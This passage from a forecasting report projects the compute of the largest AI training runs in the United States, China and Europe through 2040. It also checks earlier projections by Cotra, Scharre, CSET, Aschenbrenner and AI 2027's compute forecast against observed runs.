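The cost test also gives an upper limit for 2040. Suppose compute grew 5× per year until the largest run cost 1 per cent of world output, and developers then kept spending at that share. Compute would afterwards grow only with world output and chip performance per dollar. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has improved 1.49× per year since 2023, while its older projection assumed 1.3×. At these rates, the largest run in 2040 would use between 2×10^32 and 5×10^32 FLOP, at least 30,000 times less than the unchanged trend implies.

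If China's slower trend continues, China would run short of chips before its largest training runs became unaffordable. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, a run of 5×10^25 FLOP costs about $50 million. If performance per dollar keeps improving 1.49× per year, the Chinese run of 2040 would cost around $550 billion, which a large state could pay. But the 2035 run would need about 240 million H100-equivalents for 100 days, and China may have only about 20 million in 2030.

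### What if growth slows?

A more realistic projection lowers the growth factor in steps. For the United States, one such path has 5× growth through 2027, 2.75× through 2030 and 1.6× after that. The middle rate is the midpoint of the 2.5× to 3× that Sevilla and Edelman expected once runs stop getting longer. The calculation for 2030 is:

(5×10^26) × 5^2 × 2.75^3 ≈ 2.6×10^29 FLOP

Ten more years at 1.6× multiply that by 110.

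| Region | Growth per year | 2026 | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5× through 2027, 2.75× through 2030, then 1.6× | 2.5×10^27 | 2.6×10^29 | 2.7×10^30 | 2.9×10^31 |
| United States, if the slowdown has already begun | 2.75× through 2030, then 1.6× | 1×10^27 | 5.7×10^28 | 6.0×10^29 | 6.3×10^30 |
| China | 2.2× through 2030, then 1.8× | 5×10^25 | 1.2×10^27 | 2.2×10^28 | 4.2×10^29 |
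| Europe | 2.4× through 2030, then 1.6× | 2×10^25 | 6.6×10^26 | 7.0×10^27 | 7.3×10^28 |

The second American row gives more weight to Anthropic's disclosure. It starts from 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2026 and omits the final year of 5× growth, which lowers all later figures by a factor of 4.5.

The rate of 1.6× after 2030 is the least certain assumption, but financial and physical evidence both support something close to it. In Epoch AI's median scenario, spending on the largest cluster grows 20 per cent per year after 2030 and performance per dollar improves 1.3× per year, which together give 1.56× per year. Europe 2031 projects that growth in the world's AI power capacity will slow from 2.2× per year today to 1.25× by 2031, mainly because chipmakers will be short of the lithography machines that print the most advanced circuits. Combined with 1.4× annual growth in computation per watt, that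 gives 1.75× per year.

Growth of 1.25× per year in physical capacity is probably too high for the whole decade. Europe 2031 projects about 370 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2031. At that growth rate, capacity would reach about 2,800 gigawatts in 2040, more than 90 times its level at the beginning of 2026.

The next table starts from the same 2.6×10^29 FLOP in 2030 and varies only the last rate.

| Growth after 2030 | What it assumes | 2035 | 2040 |
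|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | Flat spending, chips improve 1.3× | 9.7×10^29 | 3.6×10^30 |
| 1.6× | Spending grows about 20%, chips improve 1.3× | 2.7×10^30 | 2.9×10^31 |
| 1.9× | Spending grows 30%, chips improve 1.49× | 6.4×10^30 | 1.6×10^32 |
| 2.5× | Today's growth in chip sales never slows | 2.5×10^31 | 2.5×10^33 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 26 in 2035 and about 700 in 2040. The bottom row also fails the cost test, because its 2040 figure is at least five times the compute that 1 per cent of world output could buy.

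If training compute grows 1.6× per year, the American path remains only just affordable. Assuming performance per dollar improves 1.3× per year from 2028, renting the hardware for the largest run costs about $58 billion in 2030 and $460 billion in 2040, or 0.26 per cent of world output. Buying the hardware costs much more. At $2 an hour, renting an H100 for 100 days costs $4,800, while Epoch AI puts the purchase price at $24,000 to $48,000 including servers and networking. At the same ratio, buying the whole cluster for the 2040 run would cost $2.3 trillion to $4.6 trillion, or 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of world output. The cluster could train several models before it wears out, but the buyer would have to finance the full price up front.

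Supplying the power would also be difficult. At the efficiency expected for 2030, a run of 2.6×10^29 FLOP would need about 18 gigawatts for 100 days or 9 gigawatts for 200 days. If efficiency keeps improving by 40 per cent per year, the 2040 run would need about 70 gigawatts for 100 days or 35 gigawatts for 200 days.

Epoch AI's scenarios also allow a check that doesn't depend on past growth in FLOP. The median one has a cluster worth $200 billion in 2030. An H100 costs about $36,000 and achieves roughly 5×10^14 FLOP/s in training. After seven years of 1.3× improvement, a run of 184 days, the length Epoch AI's median assumptions imply for 2030, gives:

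(5×10^14 ÷ 36,000) × 1.3^7 × (2×10^11) × (1.59×10^7) ≈ 2.8×10^29 FLOP

The FLOP totals in the table come from the same calculation.

| Epoch AI scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | Growth in spending after 2030 | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | None | 4×10^28 | 1.5×10^29 | 6×10^29 |
| Median | $200 billion | 20% | 2.8×10^29 | 2.6×10^30 | 2.4×10^31 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 30% | 1.4×10^30 | 1.9×10^31 | 2.6×10^32 |

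The median row almost matches the stepped American path. Epoch AI chose these dollar amounts in spring 2025, partly by asking 13 of its staff for forecasts. It cut the median from about $300 billion because training all the models in its projection would have needed too much power. Construction has since outpaced the conservative scenario. Amazon's New Carlisle site has already cost about $35 billion, though nobody is known to have used all of it for one training run.

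### Why China and Europe need their own paths

China's projected growth rate of 2.2× through 2030 is midway between the older trend of 2.9× and the 1.7× rate of the largest disclosed models since 2024. Limited chip supply could slow growth until 2028, since Huawei's output would barely increase if the company had only Chinese memory. Epoch AI also expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

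Supply may loosen after that. Chinese memory makers will still be expanding from a low base in 2030, and Epoch AI expects China's own advanced lithography machines to arrive only after that year. The assumed growth rate of 1.8× after 2030 is therefore slightly above the American rate. It could plausibly be as low as 1.3× if the machines don't work, or as high as 2.5× if they do. A government project could also raise the Chinese record in a single step. A project using a tenth of 20 million H100-equivalents could perform 6×10^27 FLOP in 100 days, five times the figure in the table for 2030.

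Europe's compute must grow at a rate of 2.4× through 2030 for its largest run to reach 7×10^26 FLOP, the central estimate from its planned capacity. After 2030, Europe would buy the same chips as the United States, so its projection uses the same 1.6× growth rate. Policy could change this projection. *Europe 2031* projects that Europe's share of world AI compute will rise to 8 per cent in 2028 and fall back to just over 5 per cent in 2031, but the share reaches 15 per cent in its more ambitious scenario. If the largest run grew in proportion, it would be about three times as large as with the share of just over 5 per cent.

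### Starting from the stock of chips

Another approach ignores past runs and asks how many chips a region will have and what share of them one run will get:

largest run = H100-equivalents × share × (9.89×10^14) × utilisation × time

Andersson Lipcsey and Negele expect chip stocks by 2030 that would allow a training run of about 10^28 FLOP in Europe and 6×10^28 FLOP in the United States, if the run used every chip in the region for 100 days at 35 per cent utilisation. These figures look like firm ceilings, because no developer will get every chip in a region. However, the stepped path for the United States reaches 2.6×10^29 FLOP in 2030, more than four times the US ceiling.

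The main reason is that this ceiling assumes an American stock of 19.4 million H100-equivalents, which is a minimum. If the trend found by Pilz and colleagues continues, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would perform 2×10^22 FLOP/s, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts. That one machine would equal about 20 million H100s, more than the minimum for the whole country. Runs may also last 200 days instead of 100, and 8-bit arithmetic would double the speed. With both changes, even 19.4 million H100-equivalents could perform 2.3×10^29 FLOP in one run.

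World chip sales give a better idea of the American stock. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, after growth of 3.3× per year since 2022. If sales growth slows to 2× per year, manufacturers will have sold about 420 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029. Europe 2031 projects that the United States will have just under 70 per cent of the world's stock in 2031, close to its share of past sales. At that share, about 290 million of the 420 million would be American.

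A single training run uses only a small part of a region's chip stock. Grok 4's training compute equals that of a 100-day run on about 3 per cent of the chips the United States had when the training began. The largest Chinese run probably used just under 1 per cent of China's stock. Mistral's cluster for Large 4 equalled 8 per cent of the European stock that Andersson Lipcsey and Negele counted, or 1 per cent of the larger stock estimated from sales data. The table applies these shares to 2030.

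| Stock in 2030 | H100-equivalents | Whole stock for 100 days | Past share of one run | Largest run at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 70% of world sales | 290 million | 9×10^29 | 3% | 2.6×10^28 |
| China, 5% of world sales | 21 million | 6×10^28 | 0.8% | 5×10^26 |
| Europe, 5% of world sales | 21 million | 6×10^28 | 1% | 6×10^26 |
| Europe, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele | 3.2 million | 1×10^28 | 8% | 8×10^26 |

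For Europe, both chip counts give nearly the same answer as the planned capacity did. The Chinese figure is less than half that of the stepped path. China's chip stock is a guess, since Huawei's forecasts are consistent with anything from about 10 million to 30 million chips.

The result for the United States is a tenth of the stepped path's 2.6×10^29 FLOP. The stepped path therefore depends on developers concentrating far more of the country's chips on one run. That path's run would need 22 million H100-equivalents, or 7.5 per cent of the American stock, even if it used 8-bit format and lasted 200 days.

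That is about what one leading laboratory might have for research. OpenAI used roughly 15 per cent of the American compute stock at the end of 2025, about half of it for research and training, but final runs have taken only about a tenth of its research compute. To reach 2.6×10^29 FLOP, a laboratory with OpenAI's share would have to stop nearly all its experiments for more than half a year. A run of 10^29 FLOP would take about two-fifths of its research compute over the same period, which is more plausible for a company that wants a record model.

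### How uncertain is each date?

The table gives central estimates from these calculations, with uncertainty in orders of magnitude. An entry of ±1 means the true figure could be ten times higher or lower.

| Region | 2026 | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.6×10^27 (±0.5) | 1×10^29 (±0.7) | 1×10^30 (±1.1) | 1×10^31 (±1.6) |
| China | 5×10^25 (±0.3) | 1.2×10^27 (±0.8) | 2×10^28 (±1.5) | 4×10^29 (±2.2) |
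| Europe | 2×10^25 (±0.3) | 7×10^26 (±0.6) | 7×10^27 (±1.2) | 7×10^28 (±1.8) |

The low end of the American range for 2026 is Grok 4's total, in case it still holds the record. The high end is slightly more computation than all of Colossus 2 could perform in 100 days. The 2030 estimate of 10^29 FLOP lies between the stepped path and the result based on past shares of the chip stock, and it matches what Sevilla and Edelman expected by the end of the decade.

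After 2030, the ranges widen because the last growth rate is uncertain. For the United States, that rate could plausibly be between 1.3× and 1.9× per year. Each end differs from 1.6× by about 0.09 orders of magnitude per year, which adds 0.4 by 2035 and 0.9 by 2040. China's wider range of 1.3× to 2.5× adds 1.4 orders of magnitude by 2040. Europe's rate could be as low as 1.2× if Mistral's spending shrinks, or about 2.1× if governments triple the region's share of world compute. These ranges are judgements without exact probabilities, but a result outside them would be surprising.

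### How small differences in growth compound

The gap between two regions changes according to a simple rule:

later gap = starting gap × (faster rate ÷ slower rate)^years

| Annual growth rates | Change in the gap after 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× and 3× | 13× | 165× | 2,100× |
| 5× and 2.9× | 15× | 230× | 3,500× |
| 2.75× and 2.2× | 3.1× | 9.3× | 28× |
| 1.8× and 1.6× | 1.8× | 3.2× | 5.9× |

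If both past trends continued, the largest American run of 2040 would be about 100,000 times the size of the largest Chinese one. But American growth will probably have to slow first, because American companies are already much closer to the limits on money and chips. In the central estimates, the American lead over China rises from about 30× in 2026 to 85× in 2030, then falls to about 26× in 2040. The lead over Europe rises from 80× to 150× by 2030 and stays there.

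China narrows the gap with the United States after 2030 only because the projection has Chinese runs growing 1.8× per year and American runs 1.6×. If the two rates were swapped, the American lead in 2040 would be about 275×, ten times the projected lead. Even at the projected rates, China would not catch up until the late 2060s.

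## What have earlier long-range models projected?

Three earlier models either give a figure for the largest training run of 2040 or supply the inputs to calculate one. Ajeya Cotra published the first in 2020 at Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker. The second appears in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, 2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The third, *AI Economy Timelines*, is a 2026 model that one developer published online with its code.

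| Projection | Published | 2030 (FLOP) | 2040 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, original inputs | 2020 | 9×10^27 | 4.6×10^30 |
| Cotra, with her later price revision | 2022 | 8.5×10^28 | 4.3×10^31 |
| Scharre, past trends continue | 2024 | 2.8×10^29 | 4×10^34 |
| Scharre, with limits on cost and hardware | 2024 | 1.9×10^28 | 6×10^29 |
| *AI Economy Timelines*, main case | 2026 | 6×10^27 | 7×10^28 |

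Scharre's two figures for 2030 and the last figure in the bottom row come directly from the models. The others were calculated from the models' inputs. For 2030, every projection except Scharre's unlimited trend is below the central estimate for the United States of 10^29 FLOP. For 2040, some projections are above the central estimate of 10^31 FLOP and others are below it.

### Cotra: what a developer would spend and what it would buy

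Cotra wanted to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. According to a summary by Epoch AI, her framework treats compute as a key bottleneck. One half of it estimates how many FLOP such a system would need, by comparison with the human brain and with biological evolution. The other half projects how many FLOP a developer could buy in each year:

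largest run = spending on the run × FLOP per dollar

For 2025, Cotra assumed spending of $1 billion, in 2020 dollars, and 4×10^17 FLOP per dollar. Spending then doubles about every two years and FLOP per dollar every two and a half. She capped spending at 1 per cent of the output of the largest national economy, which she expected to grow 3 per cent per year. For 2040, fifteen years later, that gives:

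($10^9 × 2^7.5) × (4×10^17 × 2^6) ≈ 4.6×10^30 FLOP

| Year | Spending on the run | FLOP per dollar | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4.0×10^17 | 4×10^26 |
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | 1.6×10^18 | 9×10^27 |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6.4×10^18 | 2×10^29 |
| 2040 | $181 billion | 2.6×10^19 | 4.6×10^30 |

The cap on spending, 1 per cent of American output, has no effect before 2040, because spending would not reach it until about 2042. American output was about $21 trillion in 2020, and the cap would be roughly $380 billion by 2040. Cotra expected spending to grow more slowly as it rose, so assuming steady doubling may make the later figures a little high. If spending doubled every two and a half years instead of two, the largest run of 2040 would cost $64 billion and use 1.6×10^30 FLOP.

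In 2022 Cotra concluded that her estimate of FLOP per dollar in 2020 was too low by a factor of about 9.4. She had based it on an older chip, Nvidia's V100, and on a public rental price, which is higher than what large companies pay. She did not change the growth rates, so the correction multiplies every figure in the last column by the same factor.

### How Cotra's forecast has fared

Cotra's original inputs give a forecast of 4×10^26 FLOP for 2025, close to the roughly 5×10^26 that Grok 4 used. The forecast was close because two errors cancelled out. Training Grok 4 cost about $490 million, half what she had assumed, and xAI got about 10^18 FLOP per dollar, two and a half times her assumption. Her 2022 correction addressed only the second error and overshot, assuming nearly four times as many FLOP per dollar as xAI got. It raises the 2025 forecast to 3.8×10^27 FLOP, more than seven times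 Grok 4's total.

Cotra's forecasts for earlier years were too high. She expected a training run costing $80 million by the end of 2021, but OpenAI's final run for GPT-4, completed in 2022, cost about $50 million, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Scharre uses. Part of the difference may be because her forecasts also covered models that companies never released.

After 2025, Cotra's inputs imply growth of only 1.87× per year, compared with the 5× that Epoch AI measured for leading language models. Her path reaches 7.5×10^26 FLOP in 2026, which is still plausible because nobody has published an estimate above Grok 4's. It looks too low for 2030, since Meta's Hyperion campus alone could perform 2.2×10^28 FLOP in 100 days by early 2028 if Meta's plans hold, more than twice Cotra's figure for the largest run in 2030. By 2040 her original path is within a factor of about two of the central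 US estimate, because it keeps growing 1.87× per year through a decade in which the US projection assumes 1.6×.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, also judges that Cotra came close on spending and the price of compute. It finds that she ignored how training runs would get longer and badly underestimated algorithmic progress, expecting about 30 per cent a year instead of the actual 200 per cent or so. The error about algorithms doesn't affect FLOP counts, which exclude algorithmic progress, but it did affect her main conclusion, a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI, which she moved to 2040 in 2022.

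According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), two later models, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, kept her method of estimating how much compute advanced AI would need but added the effect of AI speeding up its own development. In these models, the size of the largest run depends partly on how much work AI can already do, so it can't be projected from spending and prices alone.

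A panel of forecasters did much worse than Cotra despite having two more years of evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 80 of them "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier contests. Hadshar, writing with the institute, put their median answers into Cotra's model. The superforecasters expected the most expensive AI experiment to cost $35 million by the end of 2024, and their answers for later years imply that this cost would double only every 8.4 years. They also expected computing prices to halve every 4.1 years.

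Those answers imply that the largest training run would use about 2.5×10^25 FLOP in 2025 and about 10^27 in 2040. Grok 4, trained by an American developer, used about 20 times the 2025 figure and half the 2040 figure. GPT-4's training cost exceeded the respondents' spending forecast for 2024 in the same year they made it. However, they answered before ChatGPT was released and were not asked to forecast FLOP directly.

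### Did the trend break when CSET said it would?

Cotra assumed that spending would grow more slowly than it had in the past, while other early analysts extended the existing trend to show that it had to end. In 2018, OpenAI researchers found that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing 11.5× per year. In *AI and Compute*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) asked how long anyone could afford that growth.

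They priced compute on Google's own AI chips. A petaFLOPS-day, which is 10^15 FLOP/s kept up for a day or 8.64×10^19 FLOP, cost about $450. By the end of 2021 the trend line called for a run of just over a million petaFLOPS-days, at a cost of more than $450 million. Extending the line gave these dates:

| The trend-line run would cost as much as | Cost | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The National Ignition Facility, an American fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
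| The search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| One year of an Apollo-sized programme | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| A year of American economic output | – | June 2026 |

Cheaper computing delayed the last date only slightly, to November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years and to May 2027 if it doubled every two years. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest and might have broken already. Besides cost, they cited the limited supply of chips and the difficulty of coordinating many processors on one model.

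The trend had already broken when Lohn and Musser were writing. It implied a run of a million petaFLOPS-days, or 8.6×10^25 FLOP, by the end of 2021, but the largest published run at that point, for Google's FLAN 137B, used 2.0×10^24 FLOP, about 43 times less. Extended to June 2026, the trend line reaches roughly 5×10^30 FLOP, which is 10,000 times Grok 4's total and 2,000 times the top of the range for undisclosed American runs. Lohn and Musser also doubted that anyone would soon spend $13 billion on training a single model, and no known run has come near that.

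They were less successful in predicting what would follow, as they expected progress to depend more on better algorithms and specialised applications than on scale. Growth slowed from 11.5× to about 5× per year, but the record still rose 250-fold between FLAN 137B and Grok 4. The timing may have misled them, because the paper came out during the 18 months before GPT-4, when the record rose by only a third. CSET's later paper *Scaling AI* still described demand for the largest models as slowing, according to CSET's summary of it.

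Scharre's review of earlier work shows that forecasts of when the largest training runs would become too expensive have moved later. In 2018 Ryan Carey calculated that the cost of the largest run would exceed $20 billion, his estimate of the most private companies could pay, by 2021 or 2022, and the $200 billion limit he assumed for governments a year or two later. In 2023 Lennart Heim expected costs to pass American economic output only in the mid-2030s, and Ben Cottier expected them to pass $200 billion by 2040. By then analysts had measured slower growth in compute, which delays by years the date when costs reach a given limit. Each calculation gave a sound reason to think that a trend must end, but was a poor guide to how fast compute would grow afterwards.

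### Scharre: what happens when spending slows and chips stop improving

Scharre uses the same two factors as Cotra, but starts from an actual run and multiplies by growth in each:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in FLOP/s per dollar

He starts from GPT-4, at 2.1×10^25 FLOP and a cost of $50 million in 2022, and takes growth rates from Epoch AI's data of the time. Training compute for the largest models doubles every 7.0 months, or 3.3× per year, and chip performance per dollar doubles every 2.1 years. Spending must account for the rest of the growth in compute, so it doubles every 9.7 months.

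If those rates continued, a run would cost $8 trillion in 2036. Scharre therefore adds two limits. First, he lengthens the doubling time for spending by 1.5 months every year, a figure he calls arbitrary. Second, he assumes that chips will improve more slowly from 2027 and stop improving by 2035. He bases this on Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's argument that transistors will by then approach the size of a single silicon atom.

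The middle column below applies only the limit on spending. That column and the bottom row are calculations from Scharre's inputs.

| Year | Past trends continue | Spending slows | Spending slows and chips stall | Cost of the run if spending slows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.3×10^26 | 1.8×10^26 | 1.8×10^26 | $220 million |
| 2027 | 8.0×10^27 | 2.6×10^27 | 2.6×10^27 | $1.2 billion |
| 2030 | 2.8×10^29 | 2.6×10^28 | 1.9×10^28 | $4.3 billion |
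| 2033 | 1.0×10^31 | 2.0×10^29 | 8.1×10^28 | $12 billion |
| 2036 | 3.5×10^32 | 1.3×10^30 | 2.1×10^29 | $30 billion |
| 2040 | 4×10^34 | 1.3×10^31 | 6×10^29 | $80 billion |

With both limits, compute growth slows gradually, most noticeably after 2030. It falls from 2.4× per year between 2024 and 2027 to 1.6× between 2030 and 2033. After 2035, chips no longer improve and only spending grows, so compute rises just 1.3× per year. Scharre's chart ends in 2042, when the largest run uses a little under 10^30 FLOP.

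The limit on spending has the larger effect at first, lowering the figure about 270-fold by 2036, while the stall in chip performance lowers it a further sixfold. The effect of the stall then grows every year, to more than twentyfold by 2040. Without the stall, Scharre's inputs give 1.3×10^31 FLOP in 2040, close to the central estimate for the United States. The main difference between the two projections is therefore whether chips keep improving through the 2030s.

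Scharre's model has the best record of any here so far, though over only a short period. For 2025, his inputs give 7.4×10^26 FLOP if past trends continue and 4.7×10^26 if spending slows. Grok 4, at 5.0×10^26, is close to the second figure. The slower path also puts the cost of that run at about $410 million in 2022 dollars, not far from the estimated $490 million. For 2026, the two versions give 2.4×10^27 and 1.1×10^27 FLOP. These figures almost exactly match the range estimated for the largest American run, including undisclosed ones, so it's too early to say which version is right.

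In 2024 Scharre assumed that a large corporation could afford at most tens of billions of dollars a year, a limit that now looks too low. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Epoch AI reports that the company's internal forecasts show its data centre capacity growing from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to more than 10 in 2027. For the largest run in 2030 to cost only $4.3 billion, a sharp slowdown would have to begin almost immediately. Scharre did allow for higher spending if AI earned enough revenue, but he left it out of his calculations.

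The stall in chip progress can't be checked yet because it would begin only in 2027. So far, chip performance per dollar is still improving 1.49× per year, slightly faster than the 1.39× in Scharre's model. He presents the stall as one plausible case among many, and also cites an estimate that chips won't reach fundamental limits on energy efficiency until the mid-2040s.

Even the unlimited trend is very uncertain. Scharre gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.7 to 8.6 months for the doubling time of compute. Over the 18 years to 2040, compute would reach 5×10^36 FLOP with the shortest doubling time in that interval and 8×10^32 FLOP with the longest.

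### *AI Economy Timelines*: dividing up the world's supply

The newest of the three models first projects how many useful FLOP all the world's AI chips will perform in a year, subject to limits on capital, chips, power and data centres. It then divides that total among six uses and derives the size of the largest run from the share that goes to frontier training. Its fast, main and slow cases combine different assumptions about supply and use. The shares in the table were calculated by pairing each case with the matching supply projection.

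| Case | World supply in 2040 (FLOP per year) | Largest run in 2040 (FLOP) | Run's share in 2024 | Run's share in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast: ample capital and a race to train | 2.9×10^31 | 9.4×10^29 | 4.0% | 3.2% |
| Main | 1.65×10^31 | 6.9×10^28 | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| Slow: scarce chips, most of them serving users | 6.5×10^30 | 7.8×10^27 | 2.5% | 0.1% |

In the main case, supply grows 46 per cent per year between 2024 and 2040, or about 400-fold in total. The largest run grows only 28 per cent per year, or about 50-fold, because its share of supply shrinks more than eightfold. According to the project's documentation, the most common mistake in reading such figures is to confuse the world's yearly total with a single run.

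The main case's starting value is clearly too high for 2024. It puts that year's largest run at 1.4×10^27 FLOP, which is 28 times the compute used to train Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the record-holder at the time, and nearly three times that used for Grok 4.

The model's error is in the share of compute it assigns to the largest run, not in its estimate of total compute, which is 4.0×10^28 FLOP for 2024. About 4 million H100-equivalents running all year at 35 per cent utilisation would perform 4.4×10^28 FLOP, and the world's average stock of chips that year was probably of that order. The model assigns 3.5 per cent of its total to the largest run, but Gemini Ultra's run equals only 0.13 per cent of that total.

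The model's growth in supply, on the other hand, looks too slow. The roughly 16 million H100-equivalents working at the end of 2025 could perform 1.7×10^29 FLOP in a year at the same utilisation. If the model's supply grew steadily at its average rate, it wouldn't reach that level until about 2028.

These errors partly offset each other for now. If growth is steady, the main case reaches 2.3×10^27 FLOP in 2026, within the range estimated for the largest American run. It then falls behind quickly. It doesn't reach 4.7×10^27 FLOP until 2029, and Colossus 2 could already perform about that many in 100 days. The same growth of 28 per cent a year from Grok 4 in 2025 would give only 2×10^28 FLOP in 2040.

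The main case is best read as showing what happens if developers give most new chips to their customers. Even the fast case, at 9.4×10^29 FLOP, is a tenth of the central estimate for the United States in 2040. That estimate would take about 60 per cent of the main case's entire world supply for the year, so the estimate and the main case can't both be right. *AI Economy Timelines* is also unfinished, and does not yet include algorithmic progress or the feedback by which AI revenue pays for more chips. That feedback is the most likely way for supply to outgrow the projection.

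### Do any of these models separate the regions?

None of the earlier models projects the United States, China and Europe separately. Cotra uses the largest national economy only to set a ceiling on spending. Lohn and Musser compare costs with American economic output, and *AI Economy Timelines* divides the world's compute by use rather than by country. Because American companies hold the record for the largest training run, all of these projections are in effect for the United States.

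Scharre comes closest to projecting a second path, since he considers how export controls would affect a developer that can't buy newer chips, with China as his example. If the controls stayed at their 2023 threshold and worked perfectly, by 2027 training on permitted chips would cost about ten times as much as training on newer ones. A Chinese developer that spent $1.2 billion, the same as the leader in his slower projection, would then get about 2.6×10^26 FLOP instead of 2.6×10^27.

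Neither condition has held, because smuggling has been extensive and the US government decided to license sales of the H200. Yet the largest American runs are estimated to use about 30 times as much compute as the largest Chinese ones. That gap is three times Scharre's penalty because Chinese companies also have far less money to spend.

None of these models has a counterpart to this report's projections for China and Europe, so only the American projection can be compared with earlier work.

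## What do AI 2027, AI 2040 and similar reports assume about compute?

Several well-known scenarios about advanced AI divide the world's compute between regions, and two of them imply much larger training runs than past trends do. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a world in which AI overtakes human AI researchers during 2027. In July 2026, their non-profit, the AI Futures Project, followed it with *AI 2040*, a plan for delaying superintelligence, or AI that far outperforms the best humans in every field. *Europe 2031*, by a separate group, describes what could happen to Europe if it falls behind. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness" (2024) made a simpler argument based on compute.

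Most of these reports give compute in chips or gigawatts. The table converts each figure into an approximate FLOP count for the largest training run and compares it with the central estimates for the same date, which are interpolated from the regional figures for 2026, 2030 and 2035.

| Source of the figure | End of year | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | 2027 | 5×10^27 | – | – |
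| AI 2027 | 2027 | 4×10^28 | 7×10^27 | at most 1.5×10^26 |
| Central estimates | 2027 | 4.5×10^27 | 1.1×10^26 | 5×10^25 |
| Europe 2031 | 2031 | 5×10^28 | 1.3×10^27 | 1.5×10^27 |
| Central estimates | 2031 | 1.6×10^29 | 2×10^27 | 1.1×10^27 |
| AI 2040 | 2034 | 2×10^30 | 3×10^29 | – |
| Central estimates | 2034 | 6×10^29 | 1.1×10^28 | 4×10^27 |

Only AI 2027's American figure comes from the scenario's own list of training runs. The other scenario figures are calculations, and most assume that one run gets the same share of a region's chips as in the past.

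### Situational Awareness: counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the work of a human expert, was strikingly plausible by 2027. He estimated that training compute was growing about 3.2× (half an order of magnitude) per year and that better algorithms added as much again, so effective compute, which counts both, grew tenfold each year. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a clever secondary-school pupil, and argued that another four years of similar growth would bring another jump of that size.

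His rate has held up well. Starting from GPT-4's 2.1×10^25 FLOP in March 2023, it gives 1.7×10^27 at the end of 2026, almost exactly the central estimate for the United States. For 2030 he expected a trillion-dollar cluster equal to about 100 million H100s, which could perform 3×10^29 FLOP in 100 days, three times the central estimate. His argument is weakest in its last step, from compute to AGI, because a trend in compute doesn't show how much compute AGI needs.

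### AI 2027: how many chips would there be?

Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to AI 2027, projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by December 2027. He multiplied two growth rates:

1.35 (computation per unit of chip area) × 1.65 (chip area produced) ≈ 2.2× per year

The second rate depended on advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Dean thought suppliers could double their output of both every year, but he divided that growth factor by 1.2 because each generation is harder to make. After 2027, he expected a shortage of processor wafers to slow growth in chip area to about 1.25× per year. With the same gains in efficiency, output of computing capacity would then grow 1.7× per year, close to the 1.6× assumed for American runs after 2030.

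The forecast is now twenty months old, and most of it has done well:

| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 16 to 20 million |
| World output in 2026 | 25 million | about 23 million from Nvidia alone |
| Leading laboratory's chips, late 2025 | 1.6 million | 1.7 million (OpenAI) |
| Its compute bill for 2026 | $40 billion | about $50 billion (OpenAI) |
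| Power of all AI data centres, end of 2025 | 15 gigawatts | about 30 gigawatts |
| Largest run finished by February 2026 | 4×10^27 FLOP | 5×10^26 FLOP (largest published) |

Dean's forecast of 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027 was, if anything, slightly low. If chip sales keep growing 2.5× per year, the world will pass that number a few months earlier. He underestimated power by half because he expected each H100-equivalent to need about 750 watts, when it actually needed well over a kilowatt.

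### Why were the training runs too large?

Dean estimated the size of a single training run from the world's stock of chips. He assumed that one company, modelled on OpenAI, would raise its share of that stock from 5 per cent at the end of 2024 to 20 per cent at the end of 2027. Its computing capacity would grow 3.4× per year, because the world stock would grow 2.25× and the company's share 1.5×. Two or three companies would end up with 15 to 20 per cent each.

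| Model in the scenario | Training period | Company's share of world stock | Part of that used for training | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 to May 2025 | 6% | 40% | 1×10^27 |
| Agent-1 | July 2025 to February 2026 | 9% | 40% | 4×10^27 |
| Agent-2 | April 2026 to March 2027 | 14% | 36% | 2×10^28 |
| Agent-3 | March to August 2027 | 16% | 24% | 1×10^28 more |
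| Agent-4 | August to December 2027 | 18% | 20% | 1×10^28 more |

In AI 2027, Agent-3 and Agent-4 continue training from Agent-2, so the cumulative total by the end of 2027 is 4×10^28 FLOP. The central projection for the United States doesn't reach that total until about the beginning of 2030.

Agent-2 shows where the difference comes from. Dean put the average world stock during its training at 38 million H100-equivalents. Fourteen per cent of that, and 36 per cent of the result, is 1.9 million. Over eleven months at 35 per cent utilisation, they perform:

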